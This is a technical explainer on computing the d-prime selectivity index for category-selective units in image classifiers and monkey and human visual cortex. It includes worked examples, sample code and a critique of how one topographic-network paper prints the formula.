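# The d-prime selectivity index for finding category-selective units in image classifiers, and its limits

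## Category-selective units and where d-prime comes from

The d-prime selectivity index, written d′, measures how far a single neural network unit's responses to images of one category, such as faces, are from its responses to all other images, in standard deviations. A unit that responds equally to faces and other things scores about 0. Researchers who study image classifiers use the index to search a network's late layers for units whose values tend to be higher for images of faces, places or tools. They took the index from neurophysiology, which had taken it from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how well an observer can tell a signal from noise.

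### From an image to a class score

An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and outputs one score for each class in its training data. Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, trained several such networks on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 classes. They used colour images of 150 × 150 pixels, each of which consists of 67,500 numbers. The first of the network's six layers computes a new set of numbers from these, and each later layer computes its own set from the layer before it. Each computed number is a *unit*, and its value for a particular image is its *activation*.

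In a convolutional layer, each unit depends only on a small patch of the layer below. The network multiplies each number in the patch by a weight and adds up the products. The set of weights is a *kernel*, and the network applies the same kernel at every position, so a kernel that picks out vertical edges picks them out anywhere in the image. All the units that share one kernel make up a *channel*. The layer's output is a block of numbers, height × width × channels, so a block with 7 × 7 positions and 512 channels holds 25,088 units. In a fully connected layer, each unit takes a weighted sum of everything in the layer below, and the output is a list with no spatial positions.

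A nonlinearity usually follows the sum. Without it, the stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. The most common nonlinearity is the *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged. An experimenter can record activations before or after the ReLU. After it, many units have an activation of exactly zero for many images.

The *readout* is the final set of weights, which turns the activations of the *last feature layer* into class scores, with separate weights for each class. If a unit has a large positive weight to the class "castle", its activity raises the castle score. A unit whose weight to that class is close to zero has almost no direct effect on the castle score, however strongly it responds to castles.

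Searches for category-selective units concentrate on the late layers because most such units are there. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) scored the units of a convolutional network with its own class selectivity index, not d′, and found no class selectivity in the shallow layers. About 5% of units in the third convolutional layer were quite selective, and more than half of those in the fifth had an index above 0.6.

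The classes in the readout are often narrower than the categories that researchers test. "Castle" is one of the 565 classes in the ecoset networks and has its own score. Lu and colleagues put together the category "places" afterwards, from 500 images of ten trained classes: house, city, kitchen, mountain, road, river, jail, castle, lake and iceberg. They used "tools" more loosely than in everyday speech, to include books, tables and clocks as well as phones and knives. Their face images came from a different dataset and showed ten people, none of whom was a class in the network's training. The training objective requires the network to tell a castle from a lake but doesn't require any unit to treat the two alike, so a unit that prefers places in general is a finding about the network rather than something its designers built in. A high score for "places" can also come from a unit that responds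 strongly to houses and castles but weakly to icebergs.

### Face cells and localisers

The habit of describing single units by the category they prefer comes from recordings in monkeys, particularly in the inferotemporal cortex, a large region of the temporal lobe that handles late stages of visual processing. In 1972 Gross, Rocha-Miranda and Bender were recording there from a neuron that had not responded to any light stimulus, but it responded vigorously when they waved a hand at the screen. They spent the next twelve hours testing paper cutouts on it. The more a cutout looked to them like the shadow of a monkey's hand, the more strongly the neuron responded, and no simple physical dimension explained the ranking. At least three other neurons responded better to complex coloured patterns, such as photographs of faces or trees, than to the standard bars and slits, but the group never determined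 which features of the pictures mattered.

Cells like these were hard to find, which for a long time limited what anyone could learn from them. In *The Macaque Face Patch System* (2014), Tsao describes how this changed with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain. In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher reported a face-selective area in the human brain, in what seemed to be the same place in every subject. Tsao's group then scanned macaques and found six such areas, which they named face patches. They lowered electrodes into one of the middle patches and found that 97% of the cells that responded to images had a mean response to faces at least twice as strong as to other objects. Neuroscientists call such neurons face cells, though they can still respond somewhat to other things.

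The imaging step in that work is called a *localiser*, a standard set of images (or sounds) that an experimenter presents only to find the region or cells to study. Marvi, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) explain why human studies need one in *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions*. A region such as the fusiform face area lies in roughly the same place in everyone, but its exact position varies too much to find from anatomy alone. The experimenter therefore shows each participant faces and objects, and the part of the lateral fusiform gyrus (a fold on the underside of the brain) that responds more to faces is defined as that person's fusiform face area. Marvi and colleagues selected the top 10% of voxels, the small cubes of tissue that the scanner can resolve, within a rough anatomical outline, then measured their selectivity in scans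 that had not been used to choose them. Other localisers contrast one category with all the rest. For example, *A Probabilistic Functional Atlas of Human Occipito-Temporal Visual Cortex* compared the response to each category with the mean response to all other categories.

This method is easy to apply to a classifier, since every unit can be recorded. *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties* followed the macaque procedure closely, using 50 frontal faces and 50 images of objects, and kept the units that responded sufficiently more to the faces. *Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Networks (TDANNs) predict face selectivity topography* (2019) also used the score, rating each model unit by its d′ for faces over objects and citing an earlier study of macaque face patches for the measure. Lu and colleagues used d′ to map selectivity in a topographic network. Their network has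 no shared kernels, so every unit has its own weights, and training penalises neighbouring units for having dissimilar weights. In its last layer they found smooth regions selective for faces, for places and for tools. An ordinary convolutional network with the same number of units also had selective units, but they were scattered.

### The observer in the fog

Radar researchers did much of the early work on signal detection theory, and psychologists adopted it in the 1950s to study perception. Teaching notes from NYU introduce it with the example of someone on a foggy street at night who hears what might be footsteps, glimpses what might be a figure, and has to decide whether anybody is there. The theory assumes that all the evidence combines into a single number, which is usually larger when somebody is there than when the street is empty.

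The number varies from night to night. Over many nights, its values form a bell curve when the street is empty and a second, overlapping bell curve further to the right when somebody is there. The observer chooses a cut-off and says "yes" whenever the number exceeds it. A "yes" when somebody is there is a *hit*, and a "yes" when the street is empty is a *false alarm*. Lowering the cut-off produces more of both. The hit rate is therefore a poor measure of skill, since an observer can reach 100% by saying "yes" every night.

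What one would like to know is how far apart the curves are, wherever the observer happens to put the cut-off. The standard formula, here as teaching notes from the University of Birmingham give it, is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, the one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It returns the point below which that proportion of the curve lies, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

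It is not obvious that subtracting two such numbers should give a distance between means, but the derivation is short. Call the mean of the signal curve m₁, the mean of the noise curve m₀, their shared standard deviation σ and the cut-off c. Appalachian State University's *Theory of Signal Detectability* describes the hit rate as the area of the signal curve above the cut-off. If that area is 84%, the cut-off must lie one standard deviation below m₁, and in general z(H) = (m₁ − c)/σ. The false-alarm rate is the area of the noise curve above the same cut-off, so z(F) = (m₀ − c)/σ. Subtracting gives

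z(H) − z(F) = (m₁ − c)/σ − (m₀ − c)/σ = (m₁ − m₀)/σ

and the cut-off has dropped out. What remains is the distance between the means in standard deviations.

An observer with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a cut-off one standard deviation below the signal mean and one above the noise mean. The means are therefore about two standard deviations apart, so d′ is about 2. If the observer becomes more cautious and moves the cut-off up by one standard deviation, hits fall to 50% and false alarms to about 2.3%. Since z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.023) is about −2, d′ is still about 2.

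The cancellation works only if both curves are normal and have the same spread. When the spreads differ, there is no single σ to divide by, so the index needs a different denominator.

### From noisy trials to varied images

The derivation does not require a human observer. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, present the theory as a tool for any area of psychology that involves discriminating two types of stimuli. The evidence can also be the firing rate of one neuron in a monkey. The "observer" is then imaginary, and must use only that firing rate to say whether the monkey is looking at a face. Because the recordings contain every response, the experimenter does not need a cut-off or a count of hits, and can simply divide the difference between the two mean responses by their spread. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration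 of illusory faces* defines the index this way, as the difference in mean responses to two image categories in standard deviation units.

In a network, d′ is calculated the same way from one unit's activations, but the spread has a different origin. The signal reaching the observer in the fog is noisy, and so is a neuron, which fires differently each time the same picture appears. A classifier's activations are usually deterministic, so the same image gives the same activation on every run. Some networks have randomness during training (Lu and colleagues used dropout, which switches off a random 20% of units at each step), but it is normally off at test time. All the variation that d′ divides by then comes from differences between images, such as one face being in profile and another wearing sunglasses.

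Neuroscientists compute d′ both ways, and the two versions are easy to confuse because they use the same formula, a difference of means divided by the square root of the average of two variances. Grossman, Gaziv and colleagues (2019), in *Convergent evolution of face spaces across human face-selective neuronal groups*, recorded from electrodes in the brains of epilepsy patients and measured how sharply each face-selective site distinguished one face from another. They computed d′ between the faces that drove the site most and least, taking the variance across the three to six repetitions of each image. Their score measures how reliably the site's response separates those two faces on a single viewing, given the noise from trial to trial.

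Vinken, Sharma and Livingstone (2025), in *Mapping macaque to human cortex with natural scene responses*, measured selectivity for faces as a category. They showed each image to their macaques about 32 times on average and averaged the responses to it. They then compared 26 images with prominent faces against 255 images without faces or animals, using the standard deviations across images. The mean d′ per electrode array ranged from 1.46 to 3.71 at four sites in the inferotemporal cortex, against 0.15 in the primary visual cortex, an early stage of visual processing. This version of d′, with standard deviations taken across images, is the one that carries over to networks, because a deterministic unit has no trial-to-trial noise. A neuron's mean response over 32 trials still has noise equal to about 1/32 of the single-trial variance.

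Grossman and colleagues' version of d′ would not work in a deterministic network. Repeating an image would give the same activation each time, so both variances would be zero and any difference in activation between two images would produce an infinite score. A d′ of 2 between two face images is also not comparable to a d′ of 2 between faces and objects, even from the same electrode.

The spread of a unit's activations depends on both the unit and the photographs the experimenter collected, whereas the spread in the fog example comes from the observer and the conditions. If the experimenter replaces a varied set of faces with passport portraits, the activations to faces will probably vary less. That raises d′, unless the mean falls as well, even though the network hasn't changed.

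### Responding, representing and using

People who report a high d′ for a unit often also say that it "codes for" faces or that the network has "face detectors". These phrases can mean any of three claims, which differ in strength.

The weakest claim is that the unit *responds* more to the category, meaning that its average activation is higher for the tested images of that category than for the other tested images. d′ measures this difference in standard deviations.

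The unit *represents* the category if its activation carries the information that a face is present, rather than something that merely accompanies faces in the test images, such as round outlines or skin tones. Tsao asks how anyone knows that face cells code faces and not some other object that the experimenter has not shown yet. Nobody can show a cell every possible object. Tsao's answer relies on further experiments about which contrasts within a face drive the cells. A higher selectivity score on the original pictures would not have answered the question.

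The claim that the network *uses* the unit for the category is about what later layers do with the unit's output. A unit in the last feature layer could have a d′ of 3 for places and readout weights near zero for "castle", "lake" and the other eight place classes. It would respond to places, and might even represent them, but contribute almost nothing to classifying them. The same distinction applies to the brain. Grossman and colleagues note that a classifier that decodes faces from neural activity may not reflect how the brain uses that activity, and *Individual differences in cortical face selectivity predict behavioral performance in face recognition* treats it as an open question whether the brain reads out object selectivity for recognition at all. In a network, an experimenter can test for use directly by setting units to zero and measuring what the network gets wrong. The result need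 not match the selectivity scores. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) reports that classification improved after the deletion.

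## Computing d-prime for every unit in a layer

A d′ score is direct evidence only that a unit responds more to one category than to others, but it is easy to compute for a whole layer at once. The experimenter runs each labelled image through the trained network and records every unit's activation in a table with one row per image and one column per unit. The experimenter then calculates each unit's score from its column, using arithmetic simple enough to do by hand for a single unit. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what to put in the table, though it is also easy to get the sign of the score or the mix of comparison images wrong.

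### Choosing the layer

Lu and colleagues scored the last feature layer of their networks rather than the readout. The readout has one unit per class, so scoring it for a trained class such as "castle" mostly restates the training objective.

Their networks learned by minimising the *cross-entropy loss*, which is standard for classifiers. For each training image, the network turns its 565 class scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The loss is −log(p), where p is the probability of the correct class. The loss is about 0.69 when p = 0.5 and about 4.6 when p = 0.01. The network can reduce the loss on an image only by raising the score of the correct class relative to the other 564. Training on many photographs therefore raises the castle score for castles and lowers it for everything else. The d′ of the castle readout unit, with castles as the target images, measures how far training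 has separated those two sets of scores. A high value means that the network can recognise castles, which the experimenter could also have learned from its accuracy on them.

The loss is not quite equivalent to d′, because the loss compares all the class scores for one image, whereas d′ compares one class score across many images. If a network added 10 to every class score for some photographs and not for others, its probabilities and loss would stay the same, but the castle unit's activations would become more variable and its d′ would fall. It is also not circular to score the readout for something outside the training labels, such as whether the castle unit responds more to other places than to tools.

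Units in the last feature layer have no class labels. Truong and Hasson (2025), in *Improved robustness and functional localization in topographic CNNs through weight similarity*, note that researchers often interpret a class's readout weights as a prototype of the class. In their small ten-class networks, each prototype consists of 121 weights, one per unit. The classification loss depends on those units only through the ten class scores, so it doesn't specify what any single unit should respond to most.

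The labels could still shape the layer indirectly, since it is only one weighted sum away from the class scores. Lu and colleagues have some evidence on this from networks trained without labels, using SimCLR, a method that trains a network to represent two altered copies of the same photograph (cropped or recoloured, say) similarly. The last feature layer still developed clusters of units selective for faces, places and tools. With a readout trained on top of the frozen weights, these networks classified 41.0% of test images correctly, against 36.0% for equivalent networks trained on labels. In this architecture, category preferences in the last feature layer do not depend on category labels.

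### Scoring units or whole channels

In a fully connected layer, each unit gets its own d-prime score. In a convolutional layer, the experimenter can either score every unit or first average each channel over its positions and score the averages. For a layer with 7 × 7 positions and 512 channels, that means computing either 25,088 scores or 512.

Scoring each unit separately and scoring the channel average measure different things. Suppose a kernel responds to eyes and the test faces are all centred portraits. Units at the positions where eyes usually fall will have high face scores, while units in the same channel near the corners will score close to zero. The channel average measures whether eye-like patterns are more common in faces than in other images, wherever they occur. The average can score lower than the channel's best unit, because the corners dilute the response, or higher, because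 averaging reduces the effect of differences in eye position.

If a network averages each channel before passing it on, it makes sense to compute d-prime on the averages, because later layers receive nothing else. Truong and Hasson's networks do this. The one they trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, reduces its final convolutional layer to 256 averages, one per channel. Lu and colleagues scored each unit in their topographic networks instead. Averaging would make little sense there, because units at different positions learn separate weights and a channel is only a label for a place in the array.

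### Choosing images and recording activations

Lu and colleagues used 500 images each of faces, places and tools, so their table had 1,500 rows. The places and tools came from the ecoset test set, which the networks had not seen in training. In their 2023 preprint, they had taken these images from the validation set. The test set is the better source for the published networks, because validation loss determined when their training stopped. The faces came from a separate collection, so part of a unit's face score could reflect the style of the photographs.

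It is convenient to use the same number of images per category, since each category is the target once and part of the comparison set every other time. The images need the same size and pixel scaling as in training. It also helps to hold out some images for a second test, because the highest of several thousand scores will partly reflect chance in which images were used. In *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, Doshi and Konkle (2023) found their most face-selective unit with one image set and checked it on a second set of 400 images that looked different. The unit again responded most to faces.

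Activations can be recorded either before or after the ReLU, but the resulting d′ scores are not comparable. Suppose that before the ReLU a unit's activations follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 1 for faces and −1 for everything else. Its d′ is 2. The ReLU changes the means to about 1.08 and 0.08, which halves the difference between them. It also shrinks the standard deviations to about 0.87 and 0.26, but not enough to compensate, so d′ drops to 1.56. Lu and colleagues say they used activity after the ReLU for their maps of edge orientation in the first layer, but their methods do not specify the stage for the category scores.

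### Calculating the scores

Take a unit, unit A, with the following activations to 500 images from each category.

| Unit A | Faces | Places | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Standard deviation | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

To score the unit for faces, the experimenter splits its column into 500 target images and 1,000 comparison images. The target mean is 2.0 and the target variance is 1.0² = 1.0. The comparison mean is 1.0, halfway between the means for places and tools.

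The comparison variance has two parts. Activations vary among the places and among the tools, with a variance of 0.6² = 0.36 in each case. The two categories also have different means, each 0.2 away from the comparison mean of 1.0, which adds 0.2² = 0.04. The total is 0.40. (In general, the variance of a mixed group is the average variance within its subgroups plus the variance of the subgroup means.)

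These numbers go into the formula for the average-variance d′:

d′ = (target mean − comparison mean) / √((target variance + comparison variance) / 2)

For faces this gives (2.0 − 1.0) / √0.70 = 1.20.

The experimenter repeats the split with each of the other categories as the target. For places, the comparison images are the faces and tools, with a mean of 1.6. Their variance is 0.84, which is the average of 1.0 and 0.36 (0.68) plus 0.4² = 0.16 for the difference between the two categories' means. The score is (0.8 − 1.6) / √0.60 = −1.03. For tools, the comparison mean is 1.4 and the variance is 1.04, so the score is −0.2 / √0.70 = −0.24. Unit A responds more to faces than to the other images, less to places, and slightly less to tools.

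Doshi and Konkle used the same formula, including its signs. They used 30 images from each of eight categories: faces, bodies, cats, cars, hammers, phones, chairs and buildings. They took each category in turn as the target and compared it with the other seven.

An array library can do this for every unit in a layer at once:

```
# acts:   images × units, recorded with dropout off
# labels: the category of each image
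for c in categories:
    target     = acts[labels == c]
    comparison = acts[labels != c]
    difference = target.mean(axis=0) - comparison.mean(axis=0)
    variance   = (target.var(axis=0) + comparison.var(axis=0)) / 2
    dprime[c]  = difference / sqrt(variance)      # one score per unit

dprime[:, acts.var(axis=0) == 0] = missing        # silent units
```

The table usually fits in memory. For 1,500 images and 25,088 units, it holds about 38 million numbers and takes up about 150 megabytes. If the table for a larger layer does not fit, the experimenter can instead store three running totals for each unit and category: the number of images, the sum of the activations and the sum of their squares. These totals give the mean and variance for each category, which the experimenter can combine to get the mean and variance of any mixture of categories, as in the example of unit A. Some software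 divides by n − 1 rather than n when it computes a variance, which changes the standard deviation by 0.1% with 500 images and by 1.7% with 30.

### Units that never respond

After a ReLU, some units may output zero for every image in the test set. Both means and both variances are then zero, and the formula gives 0/0. The d-prime of these units should count as missing.

Giving silent units a score of 0 would be misleading, because a d′ of 0 means that a unit responds equally, on average, to the target and comparison images. A silent unit provides no evidence about its preferences. One that doesn't respond to faces, places or tools might still respond to a few photographs of animals. The zeros would also inflate the middle of any histogram of the scores and lower the layer's average.

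Assigning each unit to its highest-scoring category can cause a more troublesome error. If a silent unit scores 0 for all three categories, the usual function for finding the position of the maximum returns the first category. If faces come first in the list, every silent unit is labeled a face unit. Marking the scores as "not a number" does not prevent this in NumPy, because the function returns the position of the first such entry. The safe procedure is to remove silent units before assigning categories and to report how many there were. Lu and colleagues did something similar when they analyzed how varied the orientation preferences were in the first layer of their networks, excluding units that did not respond to any of the test patterns.

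Units that respond very rarely don't cause this problem. A unit that is active for only one of 500 faces, and for no other images, has a d′ of about 0.06. A unit with a constant nonzero value should also count as missing, but rounding can give it a tiny positive variance, so the code should test for a variance below a small threshold.

### Category maps in topographic networks

The scores don't measure where selective units are. In an ordinary network, a unit's position among the channels has little meaning because their order is arbitrary. Lu and colleagues wanted to know whether a network could develop patches like those in the primate brain, so they gave every unit a position. They call the result an *all-topographic neural network*, or All-TNN.

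To build one, they rearranged each layer's block of height × width × channels into a flat sheet. Units that receive input from the same part of the image form a small square on the sheet, so 256 channels would become a 16 × 16 square. The *smoothness loss*, which penalises dissimilar neighbours during training, is the average *cosine distance* between each unit's weights and those of its neighbours to the right and below. Cosine distance is zero when two lists of weights are proportional to each other. A factor α sets how much the smoothness loss counts relative to the classification loss, and they trained five networks with α set to each of 1, 10 and 100.

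Lu and colleagues laid out the units of ordinary convolutional networks on a sheet in the same way. They also trained *locally connected* controls, which were All-TNNs with α set to zero, so nothing pushed neighbouring units to be alike. The convolutional networks classified 43.2% of test images correctly, the locally connected controls 36.9%, and the All-TNNs between 34.5% and 36.0%.

Lu and colleagues drew one map of d′ per category for each network, and only the All-TNNs had smooth clusters. The locally connected networks had what they call salt-and-pepper maps, in which the preferences of neighbouring units appear unrelated. To quantify the difference, they assigned each unit to the category with its highest d′, then measured how far from a unit, on average, they had to look to find units assigned to each of the three categories. The clusters grew with α. They were absent before training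 and appeared early in it.

The locally connected control is more informative than the convolutional one because it differs from an All-TNN only in the smoothness loss. Comparing it with the All-TNN shows that learning to classify natural photographs is not enough to produce clusters. A convolutional network could hardly have produced a smooth map, because it repeats the same kernels at every position.

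It is less clear how surprising the clusters are. Units with similar weights respond to similar things, so if a unit strongly prefers faces, a training objective that keeps its neighbours' weights close to its own will tend to make them prefer faces too. No part of the objective refers to categories, so it was not certain in advance that faces, places and tools would each have their own patch. But the networks were optimised for something close to smoothness. Truong and Hasson compared this kind of constraint with one that makes neighbours' *activations* similar, and found that units with similar activations sat closer together on the sheet when the constraint was on weights.

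The smoothness constraint seems to affect where selective units are more than whether they exist. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a large video, sound and text model to arrange all its units on one smooth sheet, and trained a second version without the smoothness term. They then identified the selective units in each version and measured their responses to ten types of stimulus. The two versions matched the response profiles of the corresponding human brain regions about equally well.

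### Keeping the sign

The d′ formula in the paper by Lu and colleagues differs from the one above because its numerator is the absolute difference between the means, |μ_in − μ_out|. A unit that responds less to a category therefore gets the same score as one that responds more to it by the same amount. They also call the σ in the denominator a variance. Without a square root, unit A's face score would be 1.43 rather than 1.20.

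Unit A's scores become 1.20 for faces, 1.03 for places and 0.24 for tools. It would look almost as strong on a map of place selectivity as on the map of face selectivity, although it responds least to places. It would still be correctly assigned to faces, since 1.20 is the highest of the three scores.

The assignment is also wrong for other units. Unit B has a mean activation of 3.0 to faces, 3.0 to tools and 1.0 to places, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each category. When places are the target, the comparison images are faces and tools, which both have a mean of 3.0, so their combined variance is still 0.25 and d′ is (1.0 − 3.0) / √0.25 = −4.0. When faces are the target, the comparison images are tools and places, which have a combined mean of 2.0 and a variance of 0.25 + 1.0 = 1.25, so d′ is (3.0 − 2.0) / √0.75 = 1.15. The score for tools is the same. Faces and tools therefore tie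 for the highest signed score, which is a fair description of the unit. But places have the highest absolute score, 4.0, so the unit is labelled a place unit.

Unit B is an example of a general problem. With three categories of equal size and similar denominators, the absolute rule picks a unit's least preferred category whenever the unit's middle mean response is closer to its highest than to its lowest. This is true of any unit that responds about equally to two categories and less to the third.

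How much this matters for the All-TNN maps depends on whether the plotted scores had a sign, and the project's public GitHub repository is the place to check before reusing them. The contrast with the control networks probably holds either way. Dropping the sign could make a map look smoother than it is, since a unit that strongly prefers places and a neighbour that strongly disprefers them would get the same colour, but the control maps used the same formula and did not look smooth. The cluster labels are more likely to be affected, because if the scores were unsigned, some of the "place" clusters could consist of units that respond more to both faces and tools than to places.

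Negative scores can also be informative. AlKhamissi and colleagues report a d′ of −0.19 for a group of 340 speech-selective units when the target is scrambled speech, which keeps the low-level features of the sound but is unintelligible. The negative sign is evidence that these units respond to the structure of speech, because their response drops even though the low-level features remain. Reporting only the absolute value, 0.19, would make this look like a weak preference for scrambled speech.

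### One category against all the others

Even with the sign kept, unit B's face score of 1.15 is close to unit A's 1.20, so a list of face-selective units would probably include both or neither. But unit B responds identically to faces and tools, so no one could use its activation alone to tell a face from a tool better than chance.

The two units have similar scores because the comparison set combines images of places and tools. Computing d′ for faces against one category at a time distinguishes the units.

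| d′ | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Faces against places and tools | 1.20 | 1.15 |
| Faces against places only | 1.46 | 4.00 |
| Faces against tools only | 0.97 | 0.00 |

Unit A prefers faces to every other category. Unit B separates faces from places very well but doesn't separate them from tools, and its grouped score falls between the scores for those two comparisons.

Grouping places and tools also changes the denominator, so the face score isn't a simple average of the two pairwise scores. The gap between unit B's activations for places and tools accounts for 1.0 of the 1.25 in the comparison variance, which limits how high the score can go. Even if the unit gave exactly 3.0 to every face and tool and exactly 1.0 to every place, its face score would be only 1/√0.5, or about 1.41, while its score against places alone would be infinite.

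The grouped score also depends on the proportions of the categories in the comparison set. Unit B scores 1.15 for faces with 500 tools and 500 places. It would score 2.74 with 100 tools and 900 places, and 0.30 with 900 tools and 100 places, even though its response to each category is the same in all three cases. A larger and more varied comparison set can make the problem worse. If the comparison images came from hundreds of classes, tools might make up only a few per cent of them. Unit B could then have a very high face score, provided that it responded weakly to most of the other images, and still be unable to distinguish faces from tools.

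Doshi and Konkle found a real case in AlexNet, an older image classifier. They arranged combinations of its late features on a 20 × 20 map so that nearby map units had similar preferences. The map had a clear patch of face-selective units, but no clear patch of body-selective units when they compared bodies with the other seven categories. When they left faces out of the comparison images, body selectivity was more evident, and it appeared exactly where the face-selective units were.

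This can happen when a unit responds equally to faces and bodies. Suppose its mean response is 3.0 for both and 1.0 for the six other categories, again with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its body score is 2.44 against all seven other categories and 4.0 when faces are excluded. The score of 4.0 does not make it a body unit, because that comparison leaves out its equally strong response to faces. Doshi and Konkle similarly concluded that face and body preferences are less separable in the map as a whole than in the human brain.

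Localisers for brain scans can also group the comparison categories. The one in *CNeuroMod-THINGS, a densely-sampled fMRI dataset for visual neuroscience* (2025), for example, compares faces with bodies, written characters, places and objects all together. AlKhamissi and colleagues mostly found their units using a single comparison category. This has its own limitation, since it leaves out every category the experimenter did not choose. The units they found by comparing objects with words also responded strongly to bodies, which they discovered by measuring responses to all ten types of stimulus.

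Once a network's activations are in the table, computing every pairwise score takes almost no extra computation. There are three pairs for three categories and 28 for eight. The lowest of a category's pairwise scores is a convenient summary. It is 0.97 for unit A's preference for faces and 0 for unit B's. Unlike the grouped score, it does not change with the proportion of comparison images from each category, but it still depends on which categories the experimenter included.

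## Why the denominator combines both variances

Unit A's mean activation is 1.0 higher for faces than for places and tools. This difference means little on its own because the scale of a unit's activations is largely arbitrary. In an ordinary ReLU network, an experimenter could multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias (a constant added to its weighted sum) by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten. Doing this to Unit A would raise the difference to 10, but the next layer's input and the network's classifications would not change. A ranking of units by raw difference would therefore partly reflect how training happened to distribute scale between one layer's weights and the next.

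Dividing by a standard deviation solves this, because the standard deviation grows tenfold too. Landy similarly notes in *Signal Detection Theory* that shifting or stretching the scale on which a human observer weighs the evidence doesn't change the hit or false-alarm rates, so one may as well measure everything in standard deviations of the noise. In Landy's standard model, the signal and the noise have the same standard deviation, so it doesn't matter which one we divide by. Unit A's standard deviations differ, at 1.0 for the faces and 0.63 for the other images, so we have to choose one or combine them.

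### Why one group is not enough

The most literal translation of Landy's model would treat the comparison images as the noise and divide by their standard deviation alone. Unit A would then score 1.58 rather than 1.20.

One problem is that the size of the score then depends on which group the experimenter calls the target. Unit A's mean response is 1.2 higher for faces than for places. Dividing by the standard deviation for places (0.6) gives a preference for faces over places of 2.0, while dividing by the standard deviation for faces (1.0) gives a preference for places over faces of −1.2. Both scores describe the same difference, so there is no good reason for their sizes to differ. The average-variance d′ gives 1.46 and −1.46.

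Using both variances also fits the model that d′ comes from, which assumes that the two groups share one standard deviation. If they do, both sets of images help estimate it. For normally distributed activations, a standard deviation estimated from n images typically has a relative error of about 1/√(2n), which is 3.2% for 500 target images and 2.2% for 1,000 comparison images. Averaging the two variances and taking the square root reduces the error to 1.9%.

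Averaging the two variances does not always improve precision. A plain average gives both groups equal weight regardless of size, so it is noisier than the comparison group's variance alone once there are more than three times as many comparison images as target images. For example, Doshi and Konkle's set has 30 images per category, with one category compared against seven. The error is about 7% for the average and 5% for the 210 comparison images alone. An experimenter with a set like this needs one of the other reasons to justify averaging.

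The most practical reason is that, after a ReLU, a unit can output zero for every comparison image, so its responses to that group have no variance. Dividing by the comparison standard deviation alone would then give an infinite score to any unit that responds to the target, however weakly. Even the unit that responds to only one face out of 500 would go to the top of the list, though its d′ is 0.06 when the variances are averaged. The average variance is zero only if both groups have zero variance.

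Lu and colleagues have a different reason for averaging the two variances. They assume that both are in a similar range. This is a fair reason for using a single number, but not for choosing the average over the alternatives. The average and the alternatives all give nearly the same score when the variances are similar, so the choice matters only when the assumption fails.

### What "pooled" can mean

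In papers, the denominator is often called a "pooled" or "average" standard deviation, but these terms can refer to at least three different calculations. The table shows these calculations for unit A, along with the two versions that use only one group's standard deviation.

| Denominator | Value for unit A | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of the average variance | 0.84 | 1.20 |
| Average of the two standard deviations | 0.82 | 1.23 |
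| Square root of the variance weighted by image counts | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| Comparison standard deviation only | 0.63 | 1.58 |
| Target standard deviation only | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first row is the average-variance d′. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) give this form, with a signed numerator, for face cells in macaques.

The second row is always at least as high as the first, because the plain average of two numbers never exceeds the square root of their average square. The gap is 2.5% for unit A. It grows to about 5% when one standard deviation is twice the other, and to 12% when one is three times the other. If the unit is silent for one group, the second version is √2 times the first, or 41% higher. The two versions therefore differ most for the units that a search for selectivity is likely to find.

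The third row is the usual textbook "pooled variance", which weights each group's variance by its number of images (strictly, the number minus one). For unit A that is (500 × 1.0 + 1,000 × 0.40) / 1,500 = 0.60. *Dissociation of Attentional State and Behavioral Outcome Using Local Field Potentials* uses this version on brain recordings to compare trials in which attention was directed to one place or another, and gives the unequal numbers of trials as the reason. Weighting by group size makes sense if the true variances are equal, because both groups then estimate the same quantity and the larger group estimates it better.

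If the two variances are unequal, weighting them by image count makes the score depend on how many images of each kind the experimenter collected. Suppose the comparison set for unit A grew from 1,000 images to 9,500, with the same mix of places and tools. The count-weighted score would rise from 1.29 to 1.53, although the unit's means and variances had not changed, and it would approach 1.58 as more images were added. The average-variance score would stay at 1.20. In a search that compares one category with many others, the comparison set is nearly always larger, so count-weighting comes close to using the comparison group's variance alone and brings back the problem with silent units.

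### The formula as Lu and colleagues print it

In the journal version of their paper, Lu and colleagues define the score as

d′ = |μ_in − μ_out| / mean(σ_in, σ_out)

where "in" refers to images of the category and "out" to the rest. They describe σ as a variance, but there is no square root. In the 2023 preprint the numerator is wrong as well, because the minus sign is missing and the formula multiplies the two means instead of subtracting them. A unit that was silent for everything except faces would then get a face score of zero. The journal version restores the minus sign but leaves the denominator as it was.

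Taken literally, the journal formula gives unit A a face score of 1.0 / 0.70 = 1.43. If all the unit's activations are ten times as large, the difference between the means is 10 and the average variance is 70, so the score drops to 0.14. The form with the square root gives 1.20 in both cases. The denominator is meant to make the score independent of the activations' scale, but the literal version fails to do this because it divides a quantity in activation units by one in squared activation units.

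The formula is more likely a mistake in the write-up than an intended definition of d′. σ is the usual symbol for a standard deviation. If it means that here, the printed formula is correct, only the description beneath it is wrong, and unit A scores 1.23. If σ does mean variance and the square root was left out by mistake, unit A scores 1.20. The paper's text doesn't show whether the analysis used one of these two versions or the formula exactly as described. The project's code would show this, and it is available, according to the paper, on GitHub and the data-sharing site OSF. A simple test for any such function is to multiply the activations by ten and see whether the scores change.

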